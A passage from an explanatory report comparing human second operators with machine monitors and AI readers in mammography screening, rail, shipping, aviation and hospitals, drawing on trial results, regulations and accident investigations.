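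Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement with 31,301 women in which software classified low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Standard double reading ran in parallel for comparison. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations and detection rose by 15 per cent, but recalls also rose by nearly 15 per cent. Better detection in the examinations that radiologists read evidently more than made up for any cancers missed in the unread ones.

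Averaging the results of these studies would be a mistake. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined detection ratio for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. The Korean programme normally uses one reader, so its study added AI to the existing process, while in the Swedish studies AI replaced a human reader.

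### Services that use fewer readers

*Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening* describes how the Capital Region of Denmark stopped using a second reader for likely normal mammograms in November 2021. Each examination with an AI score of 5 or less went to one of 19 senior breast radiologists, and the region raised this limit to 7 in May 2022. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Before introducing the system, the region tested AI on the records of 114,421 women, including 791 with cancers found at screening and 327 with interval cancers, according to slides by Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme.

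*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, after the change, detected cancers rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent, and radiologists did a third fewer readings. These figures compare different years, so other changes may have contributed. The results are still reassuring, because a working service removed a human reader with no obvious loss, and its false positives fell more than expected from MASAI.

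Several Swedish regions have also introduced AI-supported screening, Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports. Britain has been more cautious. According to Kelly and colleagues, the NHS programme requires two human readers, so it would have to change its national guidelines before software could replace one. An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future screening, but the panel's view is professional advice, not a health authority's decision.

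A screening service that replaces its second reader with AI still needs people to read the images the AI does not process. Google's software could not process the images of 8.7 per cent of the women in the study by Warren and colleagues, for example because they had breast implants or more than the usual four images. In Aberdeen, a fault logged out an inactive computer session after 30 minutes and kept the images of 29 per cent of eligible women (4,992) from reaching the AI. Two people were still reading every mammogram, so no woman missed a check. A clinic that used the software as its second reader would have to notice the missing results and find someone to read the images.

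The software's results can also change when the equipment changes. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently alongside radiologists in London, using thresholds based on mammograms from 2016. It recommended recalling 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The team noticed this within about two weeks and raised the threshold. An excess of recalls is easy to see, but if the software had flagged too few women, the missed cancers might not have been found for months or years.

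### Which cancers each one misses

Human and AI readers miss somewhat different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The median size was 9 millimetres for the cancers AI missed and 21 millimetres for those humans missed. Radiologists often described the cancers as hard to see or as having indistinct edges. The difference in size comes from only 26 cases and may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that large cancers are not always obvious.

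Some software is also weak at detecting new growths. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location* reviewed 24 Norwegian cancers that radiologists had found although AI gave them a score of 7 or less. Fourteen were new since the previous mammogram. A radiologist can notice that an area was not there two years ago, even if it looks unremarkable on its own. AI can also use earlier images, as the software in PRAIM did when they were available.

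AI flags some cancers long before people recognise them. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, although it marked the exact spot in only 58 per cent of those cases. It did particularly well at first screenings, where neither the system nor the radiologists have earlier images to compare. It would have recalled 7.1 per cent of these women, compared with 11.8 per cent for the first human reader, and found slightly more cancers.

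An upgrade can raise software's test score without making it a better second reader, if it detects no more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share stayed at about 45 per cent.

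### What a cockpit or control room lacks

A second radiologist performs only the checking part of a second operator's job. If a radiologist falls ill, the images can wait until the next day, so the screening trials provide no evidence about whether a machine can act as a backup.

The check is also unusually narrow. Every examination involves looking for signs of cancer in the same few views of the breast, and software can learn from images labelled with later diagnoses. The developers of the German system trained and validated it on more than two million images. Airlines record many flights, but they have no comparable collection of decisions about whether to divert or wake a colleague, each labelled right or wrong.

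A mammogram stays the same while two readers examine it separately, and neither reader affects what the other sees. In a cockpit, each pilot's actions change what both pilots see next, so an independent assessment may be out of date by the time it is ready. Air traffic controllers have the same problem, because aircraft keep moving while the controllers discuss what to do.

Screening also allows time to deal with false alarms. Only about 8 per cent of the women flagged by AI in ScreenTrustCAD had cancer, the same share of real alerts as in the earlier example of a monitor for altitude entries. Radiologists can manage this because they can discuss each case, compare earlier images and, if still unsure, recall the woman for a test. In London the first human reading typically came about two days after the X-ray, whereas a pilot on final approach has only seconds to respond. Going around is the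 nearest equivalent to a recall, but it carries its own risks and a pilot can't do it for every doubtful alert. Operators in some control rooms can shut a plant down, which is safer than guessing but far too expensive to do whenever a monitor raises an alert.

Finally, cancers are common enough for a trial to count, but fatal airline accidents are too rare. MASAI recorded 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 in its control group, and only just met its 20 per cent margin. At the target behind the 1 per cent rule, one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours, a control group of two-pilot flights would have to fly about 930 million hours to have 93 fatal accidents. An airline trial would have to count smaller errors instead. But nearly nine in ten of the deviations that Dismukes and Berman traced had no visible effect, so a monitor could catch most deviations and still miss the few that lead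 to accidents.

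## Operating records where machines already stand in for a second person

Railroads, shipping companies, air forces, aircraft owners and hospitals have given machines some of a second person's duties. Unlike the screening software, some of these machines have acted in real emergencies. But nobody assigned the crews or equipment at random, so differences in accident records may have other causes.

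All of these machines follow fixed rules written by engineers. Learned AI is only beginning to do this kind of work. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) found more than a dozen companies developing AI products for cockpits, with some products already on sale for small aircraft. These products are too new to have a long accident record.

### Trains that brake themselves

Most American freight trains carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who leads the crew, manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The conductor also helps the engineer obey signals and speed limits, though positive train control has taken over much of that duty.

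A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position. It receives by radio the speed limits, switch positions and the point beyond which the train may not go. It repeatedly calculates the distance the train needs to slow down or stop. If the train is about to break a limit, the computer warns the engineer, then applies the brakes if the engineer does not act. It has to act early because a freight train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour that slows by 0.15 metres per second every second needs about 1,650 metres to stop.

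*Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2026) lists four kinds of accident the system is designed to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. In each case, someone has already entered the correct limit into a computer.

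The NTSB has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that positive train control could have prevented, and they killed about 300 people. Many of those trains had more than one crew member, since the average crew was about five people in the 1960s and still two in the 1990s. The system therefore guards against errors that a second person has often failed to stop.

Its operating record does not show that it can replace the conductor, because the largest railroads added it to trains that kept two-person crews. When one of these trains avoids a collision, the engineer, the conductor or the computer may have prevented it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, also identified eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform.

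Some of the conductor's most useful work falls outside the four kinds of accident. A former engineer told the FRA about a young child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and gave the child a visual warning. Other witnesses described conductors opening crossings blocked by stopped trains, in one case for an ambulance. Firefighters worried that a lone engineer might not tell them what a damaged train was carrying.

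The FRA also pointed to planned and unplanned outages of positive train control, and to failures when crews start it up. Outages alone would not make it worse than a conductor. If errors were no more common during outages, a system that was unavailable on one trip in 100 and worked perfectly on the rest would still stop about 99 per cent of the errors it covers, which few human checkers do. But an engineer used to relying on the system may make more errors when it is off, and a lone engineer would then have no other check. A railroad could send a second person when it knows about an outage in advance, but not when the system fails during a trip.

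A simpler device, the alerter, checks that the engineer is still responding. If it detects no activity for a certain time, it sounds and flashes alarms, and if the engineer does nothing, it stops the train. It doesn't have to diagnose the problem or rely on a second engineer, because a stationary train is usually safe. Like Boeing's monitor of control inputs, it can detect that someone is pressing buttons but not whether they are making good decisions.

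### The dispute over one-person train crews

Since June 2024, an FRA rule has required at least two crew members on most American trains. Small and mid-sized railroads may continue one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect. They may also start new ones that don't carry hazardous materials. In both cases they must notify the FRA, adopt certain safety rules and fit an alerter. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person. To get approval, they must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with two people.

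Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the court upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. It also rejected a challenge to the alerter requirement, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. The rule therefore remains in force, but FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule* reports that the biggest railroads asked the Trump administration to repeal it. Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025) describes a bill in Congress that would do so. The administration nevertheless defended the rule in court, and the engineers' union, BLET, thanked it for doing so. Under the approval process, the FRA invited comments in April 2026 on First Coast Railroad's request to run trains with one person, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

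Neither side has a sound comparison of accident rates. The FRA pointed out that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022, while some freight trains grew to nearly three miles long. But most of these trains had two people on board, so the rise cannot show that one-person crews are more dangerous, though it may be a good reason to be careful about further changes. One could equally use it to argue that a second person does not prevent enough errors. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, objected that the FRA had not connected the rise to crew size.

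The railroads argue that hundreds of smaller companies already run one-person trains successfully. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from the National Taxpayers Union, which supported the railroads in court, makes a similar argument. But the largest railroads use at least two people on all their main lines, so there is no record of one person running a three-mile train there. Small railroads usually run shorter, slower trains over shorter distances. Their good record is weak evidence about long trains, just as a good record with one pilot in a small propeller aircraft would be weak evidence about an airliner.

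The FRA has changed its policy on crew size more than its view of the data. When it first proposed a two-person rule in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger crews. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, partly because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. When it issued the final rule in 2024, it still lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars. Its accident form was a poor source because it recorded how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab. The NTSB recommended adding the number in the cab in 2016, after investigating a passenger train derailment.

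The FRA's 2024 rule handles this uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof from opponents of one-person crews to large railroads, which now have to show that one person is safe enough. The court's majority noted that waiting for statistical certainty would mean waiting for enough trains to crash. The court decided only that the shift was reasonable, so its ruling is not evidence that two people are safer.

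The FRA also relied on research into how crews work together and on public comments. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 per cent of which supported the rule. Many described accidents that a second crew member had prevented. These accounts are good evidence that conductors sometimes save lives, but not of how often they do. People remember a rescue and have a reason to report it, but few would write to a regulator about a conductor who distracted the engineer or missed a signal.

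The FRA's clearest example of an accident that the rule might prevent is one in which a lone engineer becomes unresponsive. But the FRA says the risk is higher with one person only if the locomotive has no device that would stop the train. The rule requires such a device, called an alerter, for one-person crews, so a simple machine probably does replace the second person for this duty. The argument for a conductor therefore depends on the other duties, such as troubleshooting, securing the train with hand brakes and helping after an accident.

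### Alarms for a lone officer on the bridge

A ship cannot simply stop when the officer on watch falls asleep, so its alarm calls another person. A 2004 study by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, published before such alarms were compulsory, found that about a third of the groundings it examined involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. A lookout beside that officer would probably have noticed the problem.

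The bridge navigational watch alarm system takes over this one part of the lookout's job. The officer has to reset it at an interval of 3 to 12 minutes by pressing a button or using the bridge equipment. If the officer does not, a light comes on. An alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds it sounds in the cabin of the captain or a backup officer. If nobody responds, the system can alert more of the crew. International rules required the alarm on new ships from 2011 and on older ships over the next three years.

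With the interval set to 12 minutes, up to 12.5 minutes can pass before anyone away from the bridge hears the alarm. A ship at 12 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles in that time, which is fine in the open ocean but may be far too much near a coast. The person woken by the alarm then needs time to reach the bridge and work out where the ship is, much like the resting pilot in extended minimum-crew operations.

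The Marine Accident Investigation Branch has investigated several groundings in which the alarm was off. In 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground on the Farne Islands, off north-east England, after the officer, who was alone on watch, fell asleep. In 2017 the *Ruyter* hit Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland, after the captain, also alone on watch, left the bridge unattended.

The grounding of the *Lysblink Seaways* in Scotland in 2015 shows that even a working alarm can fail if it is too easy to reset. The officer on watch had been drinking and was no longer paying attention. The bridge watch alarm was off, but a separate radar alarm sounded every six minutes, and the officer could reset it without leaving the chair. The ship ran onto the shore at full speed. A human lookout would have been harder to silence and might have noticed that the officer was drunk.

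Like the reviews of airline accidents, these cases leave out the successes, so they don't show how often the alarm works. They do show that the people an alarm monitors may be able to disable it. An alarm that started automatically whenever the autopilot was steering would be harder to leave off, although a drunk officer could still reset it by pressing a button.

### Aircraft that take control from the pilot

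A fighter pilot alone in the cockpit may get a warning from a colleague in another aircraft, but that colleague cannot fly the plane for them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on the F-16 in 2014, takes control only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

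In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft detected the problem and called repeatedly for the student to recover, but could not take the controls. The F-16's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive before the student could.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is stronger evidence than a drop in the accident rate, because flight data record the aircraft's path and when the system intervened. An unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without it. The count is less certain for pilots who were awake but disoriented, since some might have recovered in time on their own.

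The system largely avoids false alarms by waiting until the last moment. Its designers put harmlessness first, not getting in the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. Few pilots intentionally fly so close to the ground that only an immediate and violent recovery can save them, so an intervention at that point is nearly always justified. An airliner can't manoeuvre like that, so a similar system would have to act much earlier, when the pilot might still have a good reason for the aircraft's path. It would also need reliable position data, because it looks up the terrain at the aircraft's calculated position.

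Landing after a pilot collapses takes a much longer series of actions. Garmin's Autoland, first certified on a small single-engine aircraft in 2020, is conventional software that takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it infers that the pilot is no longer responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. This covers all four steps that a machine backup needs, from detecting the problem to landing.

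Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland switched itself on because of the cabin pressure and sent controllers a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were fit but chose to leave the system in control because of the mountains, icing conditions and unexplained loss of pressure. It landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

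The flight is good evidence that the whole sequence can work in real traffic and winter weather. But one success cannot show that the system meets the limit of one failure in 1,000 incapacitations derived from the 1 per cent rule. The flight also provides no evidence that the system can recognise a sick pilot, since it reported an incapacitation that had not happened. That error was harmless, and in thin air it makes sense to assume that the pilots are incapacitated. But these pilots could also have turned the system off if it had chosen badly, whereas a passenger could not have judged its choices in the same way.

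### The end of the Citation exemptions

The Cessna Citation is a family of small business jets, some of which are nearly alike but fall under different rules. The older transport-category versions weigh more than 12,500 pounds (about 5,700 kilograms) and legally require two pilots. Lighter versions may fly with one if they have certain additional equipment. In 1984 the FAA began to exempt the heavier versions from the two-pilot requirement, subject to conditions. It gave the exemption first to Cessna and later also to training companies, which trained and checked pilots and then authorised them to fly alone.

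The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published on 28 September, ended the exemptions after more than 40 years. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft. A review that began in 2024 had found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions' conditions did not allow, and examiners who falsified records of pilots' checks. Of 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, 13 lost or could not extend their exemptions because they had broken the conditions or did not answer the FAA's questions.

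The notice also describes two accidents in 2025. One, in May, killed six people on board and injured eight on the ground. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier from an examiner who worked for an exemption holder. The other happened in December at Statesville, North Carolina, where the pilot was flying without a qualified second pilot. The NTSB had not determined the cause of either accident when the FAA published its notice, so it is unclear whether a second pilot would have prevented them.

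The notice's main statistic is that, over 18 years, transport-category Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of lighter Citations also flown by one pilot. Because this compares aircraft rather than crew sizes, it suggests that flying alone may be more dangerous in some cockpits than in others. A summary attached to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) wrongly describes the statistic as a comparison with two-pilot flying, which would be much stronger evidence for the second pilot.

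Even this is uncertain, because the FAA calculated the rate per aircraft rather than per flight hour. If one group of aircraft flew 400 hours a year and another flew 200, the first would have twice as many accidents per aircraft at the same risk per hour. The true difference could also be larger than the FAA's figure. Some transport-category Citations fly with two pilots, and if the FAA divided the single-pilot accidents by all of these aircraft, it would have understated the rate for those flown by one pilot.

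There is no sound published comparison of accident rates for the same Citations flown with one pilot and with two. When the FAA granted the first exemption, it noted that no data showed single-pilot flying in the lighter version to be less safe than two-pilot flying in the heavier one. It also expected the exemption to produce data that could help it decide on a general rule. Four decades later, its notice ending the exemptions contains no such comparison.

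The exemption was supposed to allow pilots to fly alone only after specific training, but some did not receive that training or a valid check, so their accidents can't show how safe a properly trained lone pilot would have been. They do show that a required condition may not be met in practice. For years, the exemption depended on training companies that had no further contact with the pilots they had approved, so a pilot might not have known when an exemption ended.

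Pilots' groups asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*), then asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). In October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, acknowledged that the decision had looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data, and he agreed to continue the discussion (AIN, 2026, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*).

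Bedford was open to a new route that would combine more training with aircraft modifications (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*). The main candidate is a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval for modifying an existing design (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). Applicants would have to demonstrate equivalent safety. The certificate seems a better basis for single-pilot flying than the old exemptions, because it is easier for an inspector to check whether an aircraft has the required equipment than whether a pilot did the required training. As of late October, the FAA had discussed this route but had not restored single-pilot flying.

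### Why the accident rates are hard to compare

Accident rates per flight hour for Citations flown by one and two pilots would not isolate the effect of the second pilot, even if the FAA published them. Owners often fly their own small jets alone, while companies tend to hire two professionals. The two groups differ in experience, in how often they fly, and probably in how willing they are to cancel a trip in bad weather. Two-pilot flights could have fewer accidents for these reasons even if the second pilot never caught an error.

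The bias can also run the other way. Railroads may have assigned one-person crews to their easiest routes, which would make those crews look safer than they would be elsewhere. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences, and accident files rarely record how difficult a route was or how cautious a pilot tends to be.

Even a fair comparison takes a long time because serious accidents are rare. Suppose trains with two people have one serious accident per 10 million miles, and one-person trains have run 5 million miles without any. If one-person trains were just as safe, the chance of a clean record would be about 61 per cent. If they were twice as dangerous, it would still be 37 per cent, so the clean record is weak evidence for either possibility. One-person trains would have to run about 100 million miles to give a good chance of detecting a doubled risk.

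Two recent decisions could lead to better evidence. Railroads that receive special approval for one-person crews must send the FRA annual safety data, which the agency could compare with data from the same routes before the change. The withdrawal of the Citation exemptions also creates a natural experiment, because many of the heavier jets must now fly with a second pilot while the lighter ones can still fly with one. If the accident rate per flight hour falls in the heavier jets but not in the lighter ones, the second pilot is a likely reason. With only about 1,250 aircraft affected, a clear result could take many years. Some owners will sell their aircraft or fly less, which would change who is flying. Researchers might learn more quickly by counting lesser events, such as unstabilised approaches, if enough of these aircraft record their flight data.

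### Barcodes in place of a second nurse

Medication errors are common enough for researchers to count, so hospitals can much more easily measure how well an electronic check works. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug. The software uses fixed rules to compare them with the prescription and warns if the patient, drug, dose or time does not match. Because it works from the prescription, it provides the independent check that a second nurse often does not.

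In 2010, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reported on more than 14,000 observed medication doses, some on wards with barcode checks and some on wards without them. Non-timing errors occurred in 11.5 per cent of doses without the checks and 6.8 per cent with them. The share of doses with a potentially harmful error fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent.

This benefit is not comparable with that of a second nurse, though it looks far larger than the reduction of less than one error per 1,000 doses found in the older comparison of double-checks. Observers who watch every dose find many more errors than staff report, so they start from a much higher count. The Boston study also compared barcode scanning with ordinary practice, in which one nurse gives most drugs alone, so it shows that the scanner helps a nurse but not that it does better than a second nurse.

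Blood transfusion is a more direct case of replacement. Many hospitals have two people check the patient's identity against the label on the blood, because the wrong blood type can kill. Hospitals in Oxford introduced handheld scanners that let one nurse do this check at the bedside. The scanner prompts the nurse through each step, which should reduce the incomplete checks that are common when people rely on memory. But fatal mix-ups are too rare for one group of hospitals to show whether the scanner prevents more of them than a second person would.

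Nurses can also bypass the scanner. In 2008, a team led by the sociologist Ross Koppel described 15 kinds of workaround in American hospitals. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on a cart or a doorframe and scanned those instead of the wristband. The software then confirmed a match even though no one had checked who was in the bed. Staff overrode the system's alerts for 10.3 per cent of the medications they recorded.

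Many of these workarounds had practical causes, such as damaged wristbands, barcodes that would not scan, dead batteries and lost wireless connections. A nurse with a patient in pain and a label that will not scan has good reason to bypass the scanner. A second nurse could read the damaged label, ask the patient's name and continue the check. A hospital that removes the second nurse therefore needs a procedure for doses the scanner cannot check, and someone available to carry it out.

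## Accidents in which the second person was missing, failed or was the danger

Investigators can often use recordings to reconstruct the minutes before a crash. These reconstructions add detail that accident rates leave out, and they make it possible to ask what a second person or a monitor would have had to notice, and how much time they would have had.

### One operator in a test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).

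According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. With each change it stopped using her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at that point to avoid braking for false alarms, so the operator heard a warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

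The late recognition mattered more than the pause. At about 43 miles an hour, the car covered 23 metres in 1.2 seconds, and hard braking from that speed takes about 26 metres on a dry road. Without the pause, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, though at perhaps 15 miles an hour instead of 39. A person watching the road would have had more time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone.

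A second operator might have seen Herzberg, but would have had only a few seconds in the dark. Uber's second operators had also spent much of their time logging the software's behaviour on a laptop. The phone would have been much easier to notice, because the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. Many people would not have used a phone like that with a colleague beside them. A machine could also have noticed the phone use. A camera was filming the operator's face, but nobody had set up a system to check the images during the trip.

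The car already had another automated check, the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into it, but Uber's setup disabled this whenever Uber's own software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigators, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, but the results suggest that a simpler system with separate logic would have been a valuable second checker.

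The NTSB found that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a safeguard against complacency, but it did not conclude that a second operator would have prevented the death. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by the phone, and named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber later put two people back in each car and began monitoring their attention live.

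### A train parked on a slope

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and left for the night. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It ran about seven miles downhill and derailed at 65 miles an hour in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where explosions and fire killed 47 people.

The engineer had set seven hand brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* estimates that the train needed at least 17 and possibly as many as 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, and those would have held the train however few hand brakes were set. Later that evening the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, which stopped the compressor that kept the air brakes charged, and the air leaked away over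 roughly the next hour.

A conductor's best chance to prevent the disaster would have come when the train arrived. The conductor would have had to check that the number of brakes set met the requirement, or insist on repeating the brake test with the air brakes released. Watching the original test would not have helped, because the train passed it. The board also found that the railway had trained and supervised its crews poorly, so a conductor from the same railway might have accepted the same shortcut.

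A conductor would probably have gone off duty with the engineer before the fire. Firefighters and a track foreman sent by the railway were at the scene, but none of them knew enough about locomotive brakes to see the danger. A second person would have helped only if they were qualified and still there.

A machine would have kept monitoring the train after the operator left, and would have had most of an hour to detect the falling brake pressure. The locomotive had a device that could apply the brakes along the whole train, but it was wired in a way that did not trigger it when the firefighters cut the electrical power. The board counted this among the causes. Positive train control would not have helped, because it needs a working locomotive.

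The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 findings on causes and contributing factors, and crew size is not one of them. According to the full report, as quoted by Occupational Health & Safety (2014), the board could not determine whether running the train with one person had played a part in the engineer's failure to secure it properly or in the decision to leave it where it was. Among 16 separate findings on risk, the board warned that one-person trains might run without all the necessary defences if the regulator did not have to approve and monitor railways' plans for them. Within weeks of the accident, before the board published these findings, the Canadian government ordered railways to put at least two people on trains carrying tank cars of dangerous goods.

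### Two pilots and the same horn

Both pilots of Helios Airways Flight 522 made the same mistakes. Their Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens on 14 August 2005 with its pressurisation selector on manual, where it had been since a maintenance check the night before. According to the 2006 report of Greece's accident investigation board, the crew missed the setting while preparing the cockpit, in the checklist before engine start and in the checklist after takeoff. A green light on the panel showed that the system was in manual mode. Berman and Dismukes describe a different crew that twice overlooked a wrong switch on the same panel.

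About five minutes after takeoff, as the aircraft climbed through 12,000 feet, a horn warned that the cabin air was getting too thin. The 737 used an identical horn on the ground to warn of a wrong takeoff setting, and the pilots mistook the alarm for that warning. They kept climbing and discussed the problem by radio with the airline's staff. An engineer on the ground later recalled asking whether the pressurisation panel was set to automatic, and the captain replying with a question about circuit breakers. The crew made their last call less than eight minutes after the horn first sounded. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and kept it in a holding pattern there until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

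The two pilots' errors were strongly dependent because both had the same training, heard the same ambiguous sound and breathed the same thin air, which dulls judgement before it makes people faint. A third pilot in the cockpit would have shared these conditions. The engineer on the ground, working outside them, came closest to the right diagnosis.

The machine detected the problem early enough, but its alarm did not show what the problem was. A fixed rule could have flagged the manual setting before takeoff, when correcting it would have taken seconds. In the air, a display reading "cabin altitude" would have left the pilots far less to interpret, and the FAA later required a separate warning light of this kind on older 737s. A monitor that could also fly the aircraft would not have needed the pilots to understand the problem. Garmin's Autoland took over the King Air near Aspen because of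 low cabin pressure, the same cue.

### When a pilot is the danger

Cross-checking depends on both pilots wanting the flight to arrive. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit of an Airbus A320 at 38,000 feet over France. Within a minute, the co-pilot had lowered the selected altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes while the captain tried to get back through the locked door, then hit a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, concluded in 2016 that the co-pilot had deliberately crashed the aircraft to commit suicide.

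Detection was the easy part, because an altitude setting of 100 feet over the Alps breaks any sensible rule and a program could have flagged it within a second. On the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was also out of the cockpit, the co-pilot had briefly selected 100 feet several times. The aircraft did not dive, and the display was normal when the captain returned. The flight recorder stored those settings, but nobody looks at its data during a flight.

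An alert would have achieved little, because it would have gone to the co-pilot. Air traffic controllers noticed the unauthorised descent and kept calling, but got no answer. The aircraft's terrain alarm sounded before the impact. To save the flight, a machine would have needed the power to overrule the pilot at the controls, which is dangerous when the machine is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a sensor. The pilots could not overcome it, and 346 people died.

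A locked cockpit door can also protect a flight from one of its own pilots. In 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight to Las Vegas began to behave erratically. When he left the cockpit, the first officer brought in an off-duty pilot who was travelling as a passenger, locked the door and landed in Texas. A sensor that checks for closed eyes or a missing pulse would not have detected the problem.

The most recent case, flydubai Flight 1073, is still under investigation. On 30 September 2026, the aircraft was carrying more than 170 people from Dubai to Tel Aviv when it plunged twice over Saudi Arabia. In the steeper dive it fell more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds, according to Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026). Israeli officials said the co-pilot had attacked the captain and appeared to be trying to crash the aircraft. Pavithran's *flydubai incident*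 summarises the fuller account that prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates gave on 9 October. They allege that the co-pilot attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe as part of a plan to fly the aircraft into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's airport. They say the co-pilot confessed and claimed to have acted alone.

Prosecutors and the captain give different accounts of how help arrived. Prosecutors say a pilot assigned to the return flight saw the cockpit door opening and closing oddly, used the access code to get in and found the attack under way. The captain told reporters of opening the door from inside while lying wounded on the floor. Both accounts could be partly true. It is also unclear whether the co-pilot dived deliberately or the aircraft dived during the struggle, since a dive over Saudi Arabia does not fit a plan to reach Tel Aviv. Lampert, Hepher and colleagues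 (2026) report in *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia launches air safety probe into flydubai incident, sources say* that Saudi Arabia has opened a separate safety investigation. Such investigations are optional when someone has acted deliberately.

The accounts agree that people stopped the attack. Crew and passengers restrained the co-pilot, and the two pilots due to fly the return flight landed the plane at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. They were on board as a matter of routine, not as a precaution, because airlines regularly move crews as passengers (Jain, 2026, *Flydubai flight FZ1073 puts airline ‘deadheading’ in spotlight*).

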